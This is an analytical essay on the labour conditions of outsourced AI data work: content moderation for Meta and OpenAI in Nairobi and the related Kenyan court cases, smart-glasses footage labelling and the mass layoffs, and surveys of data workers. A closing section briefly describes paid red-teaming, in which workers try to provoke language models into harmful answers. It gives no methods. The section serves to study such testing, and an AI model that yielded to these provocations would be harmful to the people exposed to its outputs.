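OpenAI still pays people to judge text. In September 2026, *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) used leaked documents to describe hundreds of contractors who read real conversations with ChatGPT. Each contractor summarises what the user wanted, then rates and criticises several possible answers. One aim is to make ChatGPT flatter users less. OpenAI removes usernames and runs the conversations through a privacy filter, but it has acknowledged that sensitive details can get through.

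These contractors read conversations about whatever users discuss, whereas Sama's workers in Nairobi labelled passages that OpenAI had chosen for their subject matter. Contractors are told to escalate anything that raises a safety concern. This may spare them from labelling the worst material, though they still have to read enough of it to recognise the problem.

Much less is publicly known about who now labels violent and sexual text for OpenAI, or where. The company did not disclose its outsourcing firms in 2023, and the Nairobi contracts became public only because Perrigo obtained internal documents. OpenAI's wellness standards may be better than the conditions Sama's labellers described, but outsiders cannot compare them with workers' experience without knowing which firms it uses.

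## Facebook's moderators in Nairobi and their court cases

From March 2019 to March 2023, Sama's moderators in Nairobi decided which posts could stay on Facebook in much of eastern and southern Africa. They were a larger team than the one that worked for OpenAI in the same city, and a TIME article about them seems to have hastened the end of Sama's work for OpenAI. One of the moderators, Daniel Motaung, sued Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta, in 2022, and more than 180 others followed in 2023. Kenyan judges have refused to release Meta from either case, but neither had gone to trial by April 2026, so no court had finally decided whether Meta employed the moderators or owes them compensation.

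### Recruitment and daily work

Mahlet Yilma was living in Ethiopia in April 2019 when she heard that Sama wanted Amharic-speaking call centre agents who could move to Nairobi within ten days. Sama promised a work permit, a flight, a month's accommodation and a salary of at least $500. An interviewer asked what she found offensive on social media, which seemed odd for a call centre job. Her offer letter called her a content moderator, and she flew to Nairobi four days after the date on the letter without knowing what the title meant. Her sworn account appears in *Arendse & 42 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others* (2023), a ruling by Kenya's Employment and Labour Relations Court published by Kenya Law.

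Sama replied that the letter gave the job title, and that before recruits started, trainers showed them samples of the material and wellness staff tested their resilience. It said anyone could then refuse the work. This does not contradict Yilma's account, because a job title explains little to someone who has never heard of the job. By the time she learned in training what the job involved, she had moved to another country, and her right to stay there depended on Sama.

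The moderators applied Meta's rules in Meta's review software. Yilma said she watched the first and last 15 seconds of each video, had to average no more than 60 seconds per item, and handled 500 to 1,000 items a day. Sama denied that it penalised slow workers and said 1,000 items a day was impossible because it would mean a 16-hour day. Sama is right about the upper figure, but 500 items at a minute each would take a little over eight hours, which is a normal shift. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) reports a similar figure of 60 to 70 seconds from a moderator called Wabe.

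Fasica Gebrekidan reviewed posts in Amharic and Tigrinya during the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region. The first time she saw a killing on live video, she stood up and screamed without realising it. Her team leader sent her to a counsellor, who she said could only nod and listen. Wabe, who is also Ethiopian, opened a video of a massacre and recognised friends among the victims. He told Hellerstein that his supervisor refused him a five-minute break. Neither could easily have gone home to Ethiopia. Gebrekidan's confidentiality agreement also prevented her from telling her family what she had seen.

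Sama told the court that moderators could blur images, mute videos or view them in black and white, and that they had counselling every two weeks and could ask for more. It said their insurance covered mental health treatment up to 1,000,000 shillings for hospital stays and 50,000 for outpatient care. Gebrekidan objected that the counsellors were neither psychiatrists nor psychologists, while Sama produced certificates from a Kenyan counselling association. Both can be right, since a counsellor may be accredited but not trained to treat severe trauma. The insurance was also inadequate in one respect, because people with post-traumatic stress disorder mostly need outpatient treatment, for which the limit was less than $400.

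Moderators earned $429 a month, with a small extra allowance for foreigners, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *'They should care about us'*. In court papers they said they earned about $2.20 an hour, compared with $18 to $20 for moderators in other countries. Meta said its contractors must pay above the industry standard in each market. Sama's founder, Leila Janah, had defended local rates, saying much higher pay would "distort local labor markets".

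### Motaung's dismissal and the redundancies of 2023

Motaung came from South Africa in 2019, soon after university, looking for a job to support his family. In Nairobi he tried to organise a union. A TIME report excerpted by MediaWell says he led more than 100 colleagues and Sama fired him the same year. Sama said it dismissed him for bullying and coercing colleagues. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta & Sama lawsuit (re poor working conditions & human trafficking, Kenya)* reports that Sama also accused him of putting its relationship with Meta at "great risk". The second accusation makes the first harder to accept without evidence, because a contractor that fears losing its client has a motive to dismiss an organiser who has bullied nobody.

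Motaung's diagnoses include post-traumatic stress disorder and severe depression, and his epilepsy returned. On 10 May 2022 he sued Meta and Sama for himself and other moderators. He argued that misleading job advertisements amounted to forced labour, and that bringing poor workers to Nairobi under false pretences was human trafficking. He wants compensation, protection for unions and an independent audit of Sama's office. He also wants moderators employed by contractors to receive the same health care and pay scale as Meta's employees. A month later the companies asked the court to stop him talking to the press, and about 80 non-profit organisations supported him, according to Nothias, a scholar at New York University.

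On 10 January 2023 Sama told its moderators that it would stop moderating content, and 260 people stood to lose their jobs. Sama said it had decided to concentrate on labelling images for computer vision. Yilma remembered managers saying that Meta had refused to renew the contract. Meta had hired another contractor, Majorel, based in Luxembourg, to continue the work. Sama admitted that it had moved the final working day from 28 February to 31 March because Meta wanted to give Majorel time to set up.

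In March, 43 moderators sued Meta, Sama and Majorel, and others soon joined, bringing the number above 180. They called the redundancies retaliation for Motaung's suit. They also alleged that Meta had told Majorel not to hire anyone from Sama, and Yilma said Majorel had turned her down. Majorel replied that the claims rested on rumours and documents that nobody could verify, and that it alone decided whom to employ.

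Sama offered severance pay of 15 days' salary for each year worked, an extra month's salary, a flight home and a year of counselling. The moderators said they would get their money only if they signed a promise not to criticise the company. Many were foreigners whose permits depended on the job. Some of the Ethiopians said returning to Ethiopia would endanger their lives, because warlords and propagandists whose posts they had removed wanted revenge.

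In May 2023, after the redundancies, more than 150 moderators who worked on Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT announced a union for content moderators across Africa. Sama had stopped a smaller organising effort in 2019.

### Meta's defence and the court rulings

Meta gave two main reasons why the Kenyan courts should drop it from the cases. It argued that the Kenyan constitution doesn't bind its two companies, because they are registered in the United States and Ireland and have no physical or virtual presence in Kenya. The moderators used Meta's software all day to enforce its rules, but Meta also argued that they had signed contracts with Sama, which accepted that it was their employer. Sama added that Meta had hired Sama's parent company, which then subcontracted the work to the Kenyan firm.

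The moderators' lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, replied that Facebook has millions of users in Kenya, earns money from them and pays Kenya's digital service tax. She cited an Australian ruling that Valve, an American company, did business in Australia because it had many online customers there. On employment, she relied on a Kenyan precedent that a company is liable for harm caused by outsourced work that it assigns and supervises. Income from Kenyan users may show that Meta does business in the country, but to show that it was also responsible for the moderators, she needs evidence about who set their targets, pay and working conditions.

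Justice Jacob Gakeri gave the first ruling on 6 February 2023. Motaung had not obtained the court's permission to deliver legal papers to companies abroad. Gakeri thought it unfair to throw out the claim over this mistake and gave him a chance to correct it. Motaung obtained the permission in January 2024. JURIST's *Kenya Employment and Labour Court rules allows former Facebook moderator to continue* (2023) reported that Meta could be sued, which went further than Gakeri's decision.

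In the larger group's case, Justice Mathews Nderi rejected Meta's objections on 20 April 2023. He called it "immaterial" whether the alleged violations took place in a physical or a virtual space within the court's jurisdiction. On 2 June another judge, Byram Ongaya, went further and treated Meta as the moderators' "principal" employer and Sama as a secondary one. He reasoned that Meta owned the work and that Sama acted as its agent, and Kenya's Employment Act counts an employer's agents, managers and foremen as employers too. He did not accept that the moderators' jobs had become redundant, since Meta still needed moderators.

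Ongaya ordered the companies to suspend the redundancies and extend the contracts until trial. The companies also had to replace "wellness counselling" with proper medical and psychiatric care and resolve the foreign moderators' immigration status. Foxglove, a British non-profit that supports the moderators, said in *Huge ruling in Kenyan court threatens global model of outsourced content moderation* (2023) that the ruling was, as far as it knew, the first of its kind in the world.

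The moderators gained little from these orders. In August the parties began talks led by a former chief justice, but the talks collapsed in October. Mutemi accused the companies of stalling, and DW's *Kenya* (2023) reported that the moderators had rejected an offer as too low. The moderators then asked the court to punish Meta for not paying their wages as ordered. In December Nderi found that Meta had not "deliberately and contemptuously" disobeyed the court, according to Reuters' *Kenya judge finds Meta is not in contempt of court* (2023). He said the companies had done what they believed was lawful.

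The Court of Appeal decided two sets of appeals on 20 September 2024. In Kenya Law's *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others* (2024), three judges dismissed Meta's attempts to escape both suits. Their reasoning was procedural:

1. A defendant can end a case before trial on a point of law only if nobody disputes the relevant facts.
2. Whether Meta does business in Kenya, whether it employed the moderators and whether the alleged violations happened there are all disputed questions of fact.
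3. A court can settle such questions only by hearing evidence, and Meta had not even filed a sworn statement in support of its applications.
4. The cases against Meta must therefore go to trial.

The judges deliberately left all of these facts undecided. Meta can still argue at trial that it has no presence in Kenya and never employed the moderators, and it could win on either point.

In the other decision, the same three judges cancelled Ongaya's orders. They held that he had "impermissibly and dangerously delved" into disputed facts and had in effect issued a final judgment before the trial, according to The Citizen's *Court of Appeal rules Facebook owner can be sued in Kenyan courts*. By extending the contracts, he had assumed that they were still valid, which was one of the questions for trial. The moderators lost the order for psychiatric care on the same day they defeated Meta's objections.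 Ongaya's finding that Meta was the true employer no longer has force, but it still appears in accounts of the case. Nothias described it in 2026 without mentioning the reversal.

### The ruling of April 2026

Nderi was due to rule in both cases on 12 February 2026 but postponed his decisions, as Capital News' *Kenya* (2026) reported. The moderators said they might ask the chief justice to intervene. When the ruling came in April, it dealt with evidence and procedure. Capital FM's *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026) describes three decisions in the two cases, which the court now handles together:

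- Laura O'Hanlon, a Meta director, must face cross-examination about the sworn statement she made for the company.
- People who made statements for Sama and for the occupational safety authorities must do the same.
- Motaung's amended claim can proceed, despite Sama's request to dismiss it, and both companies must answer it.

The court did not find Meta or Sama liable, award any money or decide who employed the moderators. It had yet to set a date for the main hearing, and Capital FM mentions no appeal. Five days later, allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reported that the court had "ruled in favour of" 187 moderators. This probably refers to the same ruling, but a reader could easily and wrongly conclude that the moderators had won their case.

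The order to cross-examine O'Hanlon could still matter a great deal. The moderators say she was misleading when she stated that Meta had no part in hiring or dismissing them and that its moderation system had no surveillance features. Motaung's lawyers say Meta's software tracked how long workers looked at their screens. If so, Meta had detailed knowledge of each person's working day and would be harder to portray as an ordinary customer buying a service.

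### New claims in August and November 2026

In August 2026 another 30 former Sama workers sued Meta and Sama. *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni, 2026) describes people who mostly labelled images, video and sound for Meta's AI systems, including footage from its smart glasses, though newspapers called them moderators. Sama has told the court that it had separate contracts with Meta for moderation and for labelling. Sama kept the labelling work after 2023 and lost it in April 2026.

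One worker, identified as MAE, said that everything on his screen on his first day was sexual, although his job description had not mentioned such material. When he objected, Sama gave him a confidentiality agreement to sign. He said that some of the sexual and violent material showed children aged 13 to 18. Another worker filed schedules that, if genuine, show that Sama lengthened the shift from seven hours to nearly eight and a half by January 2026 and cut break time from 46 minutes to 30.

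The group wants the court to declare the confidentiality agreement void. Such a ruling could help other data workers even if the group wins no money, because these agreements keep them from warning one another, and perhaps from telling a therapist what they have seen. The reported sums are inconsistent. Muthoni gives a total of 3.6 billion shillings, or 100 million for each worker, but 30 workers at that rate would receive 3 billion. Odongo (2026), in *The human cost of keeping social media clean*, attributes the 3.6 billion claim to almost 190 moderators and seems to have merged this suit with the one from 2023.

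The Oversight Lab, an African group that campaigns for accountability in the technology industry, issued a statement in November titled "How Kenya Is Paying for Meta's Unlawful Behaviour". It called for compensation, investigations of the companies and tighter regulation of outsourcing. Ngugi (2026), in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*, summarises the group's complaint that injured workers have to pursue a contractor while the company that benefits stays out of reach. Four years of litigation over whether Meta belongs in the case support this complaint, though the statement itself adds no new proof.

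### Evidence of psychological harm

The fullest medical evidence comes from Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi. He diagnosed more than 140 former moderators with severe post-traumatic stress disorder, generalised anxiety disorder and major depression. Odongo reports from the court papers that 81 per cent of the people evaluated had severe or extremely severe post-traumatic stress, with symptoms that lasted at least a year after they left the job. At least 40 were misusing alcohol, drugs or medicines such as sleeping pills.

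The moderators who were assessed were all suing, and people who feel badly hurt are more likely to sue and to agree to an assessment, but this self-selection cannot account for the whole result. If all 140 diagnosed moderators were among the 260 whom Sama made redundant, they would make up 54 per cent of that group even if everyone else in it was healthy. If 81 per cent of the 140 were severely ill, that would be about 113 people, or 44 per cent of the 260. The true shares could be lower if some of those assessed had left earlier, because the total should then include everyone who worked there from 2019 onwards.

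It is harder to show how much of the illness came from the job. Kanyanya concluded that moderation was the main cause, but he assessed people for one side of a lawsuit and, as far as the press reports show, had no comparison group. Some of the moderators were war refugees, and war alone can cause post-traumatic stress. By the time of the assessments, the moderators had also lost their jobs, which can cause depression, and many risked losing their right to stay in Kenya.

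Researchers could separate these causes by assessing people with similar histories who worked for Sama in the same years but labelled harmless images. Sama may also have useful records, since it told the court that wellness professionals had tested every recruit's resilience before any moderation began. If those tests were reliable, they would show who was already unwell in 2019, which could support or undermine Sama's denial that the job had caused any illness.

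Some symptoms can be linked to the moderators' work even without a comparison group. Four moderators developed an intense aversion to patterns of small holes after seeing holes in decomposing bodies. Gebrekidan had flashbacks to a particular killing she had watched at work. Unemployment doesn't explain either symptom, though it could well have made both worse.

Outside the lawsuits, *Content Moderator Mental Health, Secondary Trauma, and Well-being* (Spence et al., 2024) surveyed content moderators. Those who saw distressing material more often reported more psychological distress and more secondary trauma (trauma symptoms from exposure to other people's suffering). Comparing moderators with one another partly makes up for the lack of a control group from outside the profession. But the survey measured exposure and distress at the same time, and people who feel worse may remember seeing more.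 The survey would also have missed anyone who had already quit because of the work, which would make the profession look healthier than it is.

The link with distress was weaker among moderators who had supportive colleagues and heard that their work mattered. Both are cheap to provide, but Gebrekidan described a Nairobi workplace where people feared colleagues would report them to management.

### The American settlement

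Meta has paid moderators in the United States for psychological injury. Selena Scola, who moderated Facebook in California through a contractor, sued the company in September 2018. In May 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to 11,250 current and former moderators in four states, without admitting wrongdoing. Each would get at least $1,000, and people with a diagnosis could claim more. The settlement averages about $4,600 per person before legal fees, a modest sum for a lasting illness.

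These moderators also worked for contractors, but Facebook still paid to settle their case. The settlement sets no precedent, and Kenyan law may treat a company's responsibility for its contractors' staff differently. But it shows that Facebook could accept that responsibility when an American court was about to hear the case.

In the American settlement, Facebook also agreed to give moderators who regularly saw graphic material weekly individual sessions with a licensed mental health professional and monthly group therapy. Sama says it scheduled one session every two weeks, and the moderators dispute its counsellors' qualifications. The TRUST Code asks whether a practice would be acceptable at home. The difference in care is stronger evidence on that question than the gap in pay, because the settlement is a written standard that the same company accepted for the same work. Sama's moderators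 worked in Nairobi for almost three years after Facebook accepted it.

The Kenyan moderators have won no damages. Scola's case took 20 months to settle, while Motaung's had still not reached trial after nearly four years. The Kenyan claims are much larger per person. The Citizen reports that each member of the 2023 group wants a year's salary and 30 million shillings (about $230,000) in damages. For 185 people, the damages would total roughly $43 million, not far below what Facebook paid in the Scola settlement to a group 60 times as large. Nation's *Kenyan judge declines to suspend case against Facebook* gives a total of 25.9 billion shillings, or about $200 million. The Kenyan claims cover unfair dismissal and violations of constitutional rights as well as trauma, and claimants often ask for far more than they expect to receive. The $1,000 minimum payment in the American settlement would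 be more than two months' pay for a moderator in Nairobi.

### The move to Ghana

When Sama stopped moderating in 2023, the work first went to Majorel's office in Nairobi. Kenyan courts could also hear claims about conditions there, so this move would not have helped Meta escape Kenyan law. The work later moved to Ghana. In April 2025 the Guardian reported that about 150 people were moderating Meta's content in Accra for Majorel, which by then belonged to Teleperformance. The moderators described depression, insomnia and drug use, and lawyers were preparing to sue. Teleperformance said it provided licensed psychologists.

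The timing suggests that the Kenyan lawsuits influenced the move. By the end of 2023, Kenyan judges had twice refused to release Meta from the case and had ordered better care, so a client that wanted to limit its legal risk had good reason to leave. Language is a weak alternative explanation for moving work in Amharic or Somali, because a firm in Accra would have to bring in speakers from the other side of the continent.

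Lower pay explains the move equally well. The Guardian reported basic pay in Accra of about £64 a month, rising to about £243 with the highest bonuses. Even the higher figure, around $320, is about a quarter less than Sama had paid in Nairobi. Pay and legal risk were both lower in Ghana, so the move alone cannot show which of them mattered to Meta. Internal documents comparing possible sites or a case in which a client moved similar work to a country with higher wages but weaker courts might settle the question.

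### How permissive Kenya has been

If Meta left to avoid the courts, Kenya was not as lightly regulated as its reputation suggests. Kenyan judges kept Meta, a foreign company, in two employment cases before any trial. In a third case, two Ethiopians and a Kenyan rights group accuse Meta of spreading hatred that led to killings in the Tigray war, and they want it to employ enough moderators with the right language skills. The High Court rejected Meta's objection to its jurisdiction in that case too, in April 2025. Omelo and Nyarianya, in *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers*, report another judgment, which gives outsourced workers in Kenya the right to join unions and benefit from collective agreements. That ruling bears directly on the union Motaung was trying to form when Sama dismissed him.

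Kenya's government has been friendlier to the industry. In *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, Gathimba (2026) argues that the government wants outsourcing jobs and has in effect taken Meta's side. The 2024 bill to shield client companies fits that view. The courts have also been slow, and the only order that would have given the moderators psychiatric care was lost on appeal. A moderator who fell ill in 2019 can keep suing Meta, but Kenyan law has so far provided no treatment or compensation.

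## Meta's smart-glasses footage and the end of its contract with Sama

After Sama stopped moderating Facebook posts in 2023, its Nairobi staff continued labelling images, video and sound for Meta's AI systems. Some of this material came from Meta's smart glasses, which have a camera and microphones. In February 2026 labellers told two Swedish newspapers that they were watching footage of people undressing, using the toilet and having sex. Seven weeks later Sama told 1,108 employees that it was laying them off because Meta had ended a major contract.

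### What the labellers saw

Someone wearing the glasses can ask Meta's AI about whatever is in view, such as a plant or a foreign menu. The glasses send a picture to Meta, which may use it to improve the system. According to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw*, Sama's workers labelled such material to help the AI learn to interpret what the glasses capture.

The newspapers, Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten, worked with the Kenyan journalist Naipanoi Lepapa and published their report on 27 February, according to TechCabal's *Kenyan workers training Meta's AI glasses*. Labellers also described seeing bank cards and pornography and hearing conversations about crime. Fortune (2026) quotes one of them: "We see everything, from living rooms to naked bodies."

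Some of the pictures were probably taken by accident. UploadVR, a site that covers virtual reality, explains that a software update made the glasses far more likely to take a picture after wrongly detecting the phrase "Hey Meta". In the United States and Canada, a continuous mode called Live AI can also capture video clips this way.

Meta said contractors review only what users choose to share, and it filters the material to protect privacy. But a user who agrees to share questions about plants has not knowingly shared a picture that the glasses took by mistake in a bathroom, and a partner or guest in the picture has not agreed to share it at all.

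### From the report to the layoffs

By 5 March the British and Irish data protection authorities had written to ask Meta about its safeguards (Figueiredo and Brandstätter, 2026, *Meta faces UK, EU privacy scrutiny after report on AI glasses*). The next day the Oversight Lab asked Kenya's data protection commissioner to investigate. The Lab's director, Mercy Mutemi, is the lawyer who represents Facebook's former moderators. In BAKE's *The Oversight Lab has Lodged a Request to The ODPC*, she praises the labellers for speaking out and threatens legal action if Meta or Sama retaliates against them.

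Sama issued the redundancy notices on 16 April. Workers had six days' notice, according to WeeTracker's *Kenyan Data Workers Who Flagged Meta Smart Glasses Sex Videos Fired* (2026). TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* reports that Sama said it had tried to persuade Meta to save the jobs and was following the redundancy section of Kenya's Employment Act.

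The parties disagree about why the contract ended. Meta told the BBC that it stopped working with Sama because "they don't meet our standards". Sama defended its work and said Meta had never notified it of a failure. A Kenyan workers' organisation said the real reason was that workers had spoken out, and WeeTracker notes that Meta did not directly address this accusation.

Meta's explanation is hard to assess without knowing which standards the company meant. If it meant the quality of the labels, it should have test results or warnings from before 27 February, and publishing them would do much to refute the charge of retaliation. If it meant confidentiality, Meta and the workers' organisation could be describing the same decision, because the workers' speaking to reporters would have been the breach. Meta may also have wanted to distance itself from a scandal without meaning to punish anyone.

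The timing supports the workers' organisation's claim but does not prove it. Sama's staff had seen something similar before. In 2022 Sama dropped its OpenAI work within weeks of a critical article in TIME, and in 2023 its moderation work for Meta ended less than a year after a moderator sued. Whatever the motives were, a labeller in Nairobi could reasonably conclude that speaking to a journalist may lead to hundreds of colleagues losing their jobs.

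WeeTracker writes that the laid-off workers had been labelling footage from the glasses, but neither Meta nor Sama has said so. Tech-ish, a Kenyan technology site, points out that neither company has said whether the glasses project was the one that ended. Sama said only that "a significant number" of the 1,108 laid-off workers had worked on the cancelled project, so some of them may never have seen the footage.

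### Investigations and lawsuits

Kenya's data protection commissioner, Immaculate Kassait, confirmed on 31 March that she had opened an investigation on her own initiative. More than 150 organisations and individuals had backed a request for one. Her letter, quoted in Nation.Africa's *Kenya joins UK, US in probing controversial Ray-Ban Meta AI glasses*, covers privacy and the use of personal data to train Meta's AI. It does not mention the labellers' working conditions, although the Oversight Lab had raised them. Kassait promised to announce the outcome, but no findings appear to be public. She is due to leave office, and Ngugi (2026), in *Lydia Chelagat Nominated as Kenya’s Data Commissioner to Succeed Immaculate Kassait*, reported in November that parliament still had to vet her successor.

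The only step known for certain in the British proceedings is the letter asking Meta for information, which need not lead to a formal investigation, though news reports call the proceedings an inquiry. The Information Commissioner's Office refused a request to see the correspondence, according to its disclosure log entry *IC-487988-F4L7* (2026).

Buyers of the glasses sued Meta in a federal court in California in March. They say that Meta advertised the glasses as "designed for privacy, controlled by you" while sending recordings to contractors who could view them. *‘Feeding the beast’* (Hong, 2026) reports that an amended complaint of 31 August added bystanders whom the glasses recorded without their knowledge. Meta denies the allegations and says it reviews data as many other companies do. The case was still undecided in September.

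More suits followed that month. The News International's *Meta faces lawsuit over Ray-Ban glasses and privacy concerns* (2026) reports a suit by more than 70 people. *New Meta smart glasses class action could test where privacy claims land* (Sellers, 2026) describes a 230-page complaint that combines wiretapping claims with a claim that the product is defective. Two Democratic senators have since opened their own investigation, according to Law360's *Meta Faces Senate Inquiry Over AI Glasses Privacy Risks*.

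The plaintiffs in these American suits are the people in the footage or the owners of the glasses. The labellers figure in the suits only because their viewing of the footage is part of the claimed injury. MediaPost's *Lawsuits Mount Over Meta's Smart Glasses* (2026) reports that users object to the exposure of sensitive footage to paid reviewers abroad. If the plaintiffs win, Meta may have to show fewer such recordings to anyone, which would help future labellers, but labellers who have already watched them would receive nothing.

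European law also affects the labellers because it helps determine whether footage from Europe may reach Nairobi. Hamburg's regulator found that neither consent nor "legitimate interest", a legal ground for using personal data without consent, allows AI training on bystanders' data (Rijo, 2026, *Hamburg regulator finds Ray-Ban Meta glasses expose bystanders without consent*). The EU's data protection board took the view that manufacturers must warn bystanders and cannot leave this to the wearer (Rijo, 2026, *EDPB says smart glasses makers can't rely on wearers*).

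EU member states now support changes that would expressly recognise legitimate interest as a basis for AI training and remove people's unconditional right to object, according to *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* (Soares, 2026). *Kassait wins global privacy award* (Msafiri) reports that the EU and Kenya are also close to recognising each other's data protection as adequate. That would make it easier to send European recordings to Kenyan labellers.

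### Watching people who do not know

A labeller who watches a stranger undress takes part in the wrong, because being watched is a large part of what harms the stranger, whereas a moderator who watches a killing sees a wrong that somebody else has already committed. Psychologists use the term moral injury for lasting guilt or shame from doing, or failing to prevent, something that violates one's own values. A labeller can suffer it from footage that isn't violent and that might not even be unpleasant to see in another setting.

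Content moderators can tell themselves that removing a video protects other people, and hearing that their work matters seems to help them cope. Labelling footage of someone in a bathroom helps develop a consumer product but does nothing for the person filmed. Nurses and police officers also see people naked or in distress, but patients have usually consented, and the law limits what officers may do.

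*'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) describes the related case of Michael Geoffrey Asia, a Kenyan data worker who had not worked on Meta's glasses. He labelled pornography for eight hours a day, then worked a second job writing sexual messages for AI companions. He believed he was writing to lonely Americans, and his instructions were to switch between invented male and female characters. He developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder, and could no longer be intimate with his wife. Nobody can separate the effects of the pornography and the deception from one man's account. The public evidence on the people who worked on Meta's glasses is also testimony, without any published medical assessment.

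The usual safeguards do not work well against this harm. Counselling can help a labeller cope with having watched someone, but it does not undo the intrusion on that person. Blurring an intimate picture before it reaches Nairobi would protect both the labeller and the person in it, whereas blurring a killing protects only the moderator. The best protection is to filter such pictures out before they enter the queue. When the filter misses one, labellers need a button that removes it without affecting their speed targets, and someone at the client company should be required to delete it.

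Sama's workers seem to have had little protection if they objected, judging by the labeller who said that Sama answered his complaint with a confidentiality agreement. Secrecy is easier to justify here than in most data work, because a labeller who gossips about a recording makes the intrusion worse. But an agreement could forbid workers from describing identifiable people and still let them report that the recordings exist. The Data Labelers Association, whose secretary general is Asia, is campaigning against the broader agreements.

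### What a client owes when it leaves

If the Declaration of Helsinki's rule on care after a trial applied to data work, Meta would have had to set aside money for workers' later counselling when it signed the contract. After the layoffs, Sama promised counselling and help finding other work, but a contractor that has just lost a major client may not have the money to keep that promise.

The parallel is weaker for wages. A trial participant needs the treatment because of an illness, while almost everyone needs an income, and no client can promise to buy labels forever. But a client can decide how suddenly it leaves. The workers in 2026 had six days' notice, whereas Sama kept its moderators on for an extra month in 2023 to suit Meta, so Meta can arrange a slower exit when it needs one.

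In the United States, the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act generally requires larger employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. An employer may give less if a major client cancels unexpectedly, so Sama might not have owed the full 60 days even under American law. This is a reason to place the duty of notice on the client, which knows first that it is leaving.

Each extra month of notice would have cost about 34 million shillings, or $260,000, if all 1,108 people were paid Sama's 2025 minimum of 30,805 shillings a month. Salaries above the minimum would raise that figure, but the cost would still have been modest compared with the contract, which WeeTracker describes as worth several million dollars.

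*Mass layoffs in Kenya raise serious concerns*, a statement by the labour rights organisation Equidem, asks Meta and Sama for a lawful redundancy process, adequate severance pay and lasting support. It also asks Kenya's government to investigate whether the companies broke the rules on notice and consultation. Equidem's main criticism is that Meta ended the contract when it could have corrected the harm. If Sama did fall short, Meta could have insisted on improvements while it was still a customer. A client that discovers a dangerous task should stop it at once, but it can keep paying the workers while it finds them safer work.

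A duty of this kind could backfire, because clients that must pay to leave an outsourcing firm may move to online platforms, where labellers are independent contractors and nobody has to announce a layoff. The duty would therefore have to cover platform work too, or the clients that offer labellers the least security would avoid the payment.

### Data workers outside Sama

WageIndicator, a wage research organisation, surveyed 57 Kenyan data workers with the help of the Data Labelers Association during the layoffs, and published the results in *Life After Meta* (2026). Their average age was about 27, and most had a bachelor's degree. Nine in ten were worried about their future, and six in ten found the work mentally exhausting. Some men reported 229 paid hours in a month, or about 53 a week. Women did an average of 20 unpaid hours a month.

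After adjusting for hours, WageIndicator found that 94 per cent of the women and 72 per cent of the men earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs. Only two in ten men and none of the women earned its "Living Tariff", an estimate of what self-employed people need to cover living costs and work expenses such as internet access and electricity.

In the month before the survey, women earned an average of 21,850 shillings from their main platform or employer, and men 26,107. Joan Kinyua, the association's president, says that women earn much less than men for comparable work. These averages do not show whether she is right, because they do not account for hours and the men may have worked longer. Women did better than men when hourly pay was compared with the minimum wage.

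Both averages are below Sama's lowest full-time wage, so the people Sama laid off may have earned more than many other Kenyan data workers and may struggle to match that pay. Edwin Mwaura, who has labelled data for eight years, told WageIndicator that ordinary companies see no value in his experience.

The sample is too small and too self-selected to describe all Kenyan data workers. Even if the 57 respondents had been chosen at random, the figure of six in ten could be off by 13 percentage points either way. They answered voluntarily through an association that campaigns on these issues, while colleagues were losing their jobs. WageIndicator acknowledges that the timing may have increased the share who were worried.

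Equidem's *Scroll. Click. Suffer.*, which draws on interviews with moderators and labellers in several countries, suggests that working conditions in Kenya are not unusual. It describes psychological harm, demanding targets, poor access to mental health care and insecure jobs with contractors. Such interviews can show how a client's decisions affect workers in different places, but not how many are affected, and people with bad experiences may be more willing to talk. Equidem also campaigns for binding laws, and its statement on the layoffs treats Meta's responsibility for the moderators as established, although the Court of Appeal left that question for trial.

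Low pay and insecurity thus appear to be common well beyond Sama. It is much less clear whether other clients leave as abruptly as Meta did, since neither study measured how much notice workers receive when a contract ends. Kenya's labour authorities could find out fairly easily, because employers have to notify them of redundancies. Officials could count how many layoffs at outsourcing firms followed the loss of a client and how many days' notice the workers received.

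## Paid red-teaming in richer and poorer countries

Red-teamers, unlike the labellers in Nairobi, may spend hours posing as a racist or a would-be poisoner to get a model to give an answer it should refuse. AI companies buy some of this work from contractors, but there is much less evidence that they send it to poorer countries than there is for labelling. Much of what researchers know about the work's effects comes from the United States and China.

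### Who does the work, and where

Google, Meta and Microsoft employ their own red teams. In the essay *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (2024), Gillespie, Shaw and two other Microsoft researchers note that such employees usually have secure jobs but may not be free to refuse an assignment or raise concerns in public. Red-team employees probably work near the engineers whose models they test, which for these companies usually means in a rich country.

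Companies also consult outside experts. OpenAI asked more than 50 of them to test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, mostly from cybersecurity and from trust and safety, the field that deals with abuse on online platforms. Companies sometimes reward such experts with free use of a model, job prospects or prestige instead of money. People with another profession can refuse an unpleasant task much more easily than people who need the next hour's pay. So can volunteers, such as the at least 2,000 people who attacked chatbots at DEF CON, an American hacking conference, in 2023.

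Crowd contractors are the red-teamers whose position most resembles that of the labellers in Nairobi. For a 2022 study, Anthropic hired several hundred crowdworkers without special training, all living in the United States, and told them to "make the AI behave badly". They then judged how harmful the answers were. Gillespie and colleagues say that companies increasingly pass red-teaming to data work vendors, "often overseas". They give no figures and name no countries, and they describe their essay as a set of observations rather than survey results.

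Nobody can yet say what share of paid red-teaming happens in poorer countries. Gillespie and colleagues complain that outside researchers have little chance to study commercial red teams and that companies have little reason to disclose much. In a typical statement about its Claude 3 models, Anthropic said that contractors' tasks included adversarial testing but did not say where the contractors lived. Payslips, contracts and court papers have filled part of this gap for labelling in Nairobi, but no comparable documents about red-teaming in a poorer country seem to have become public.

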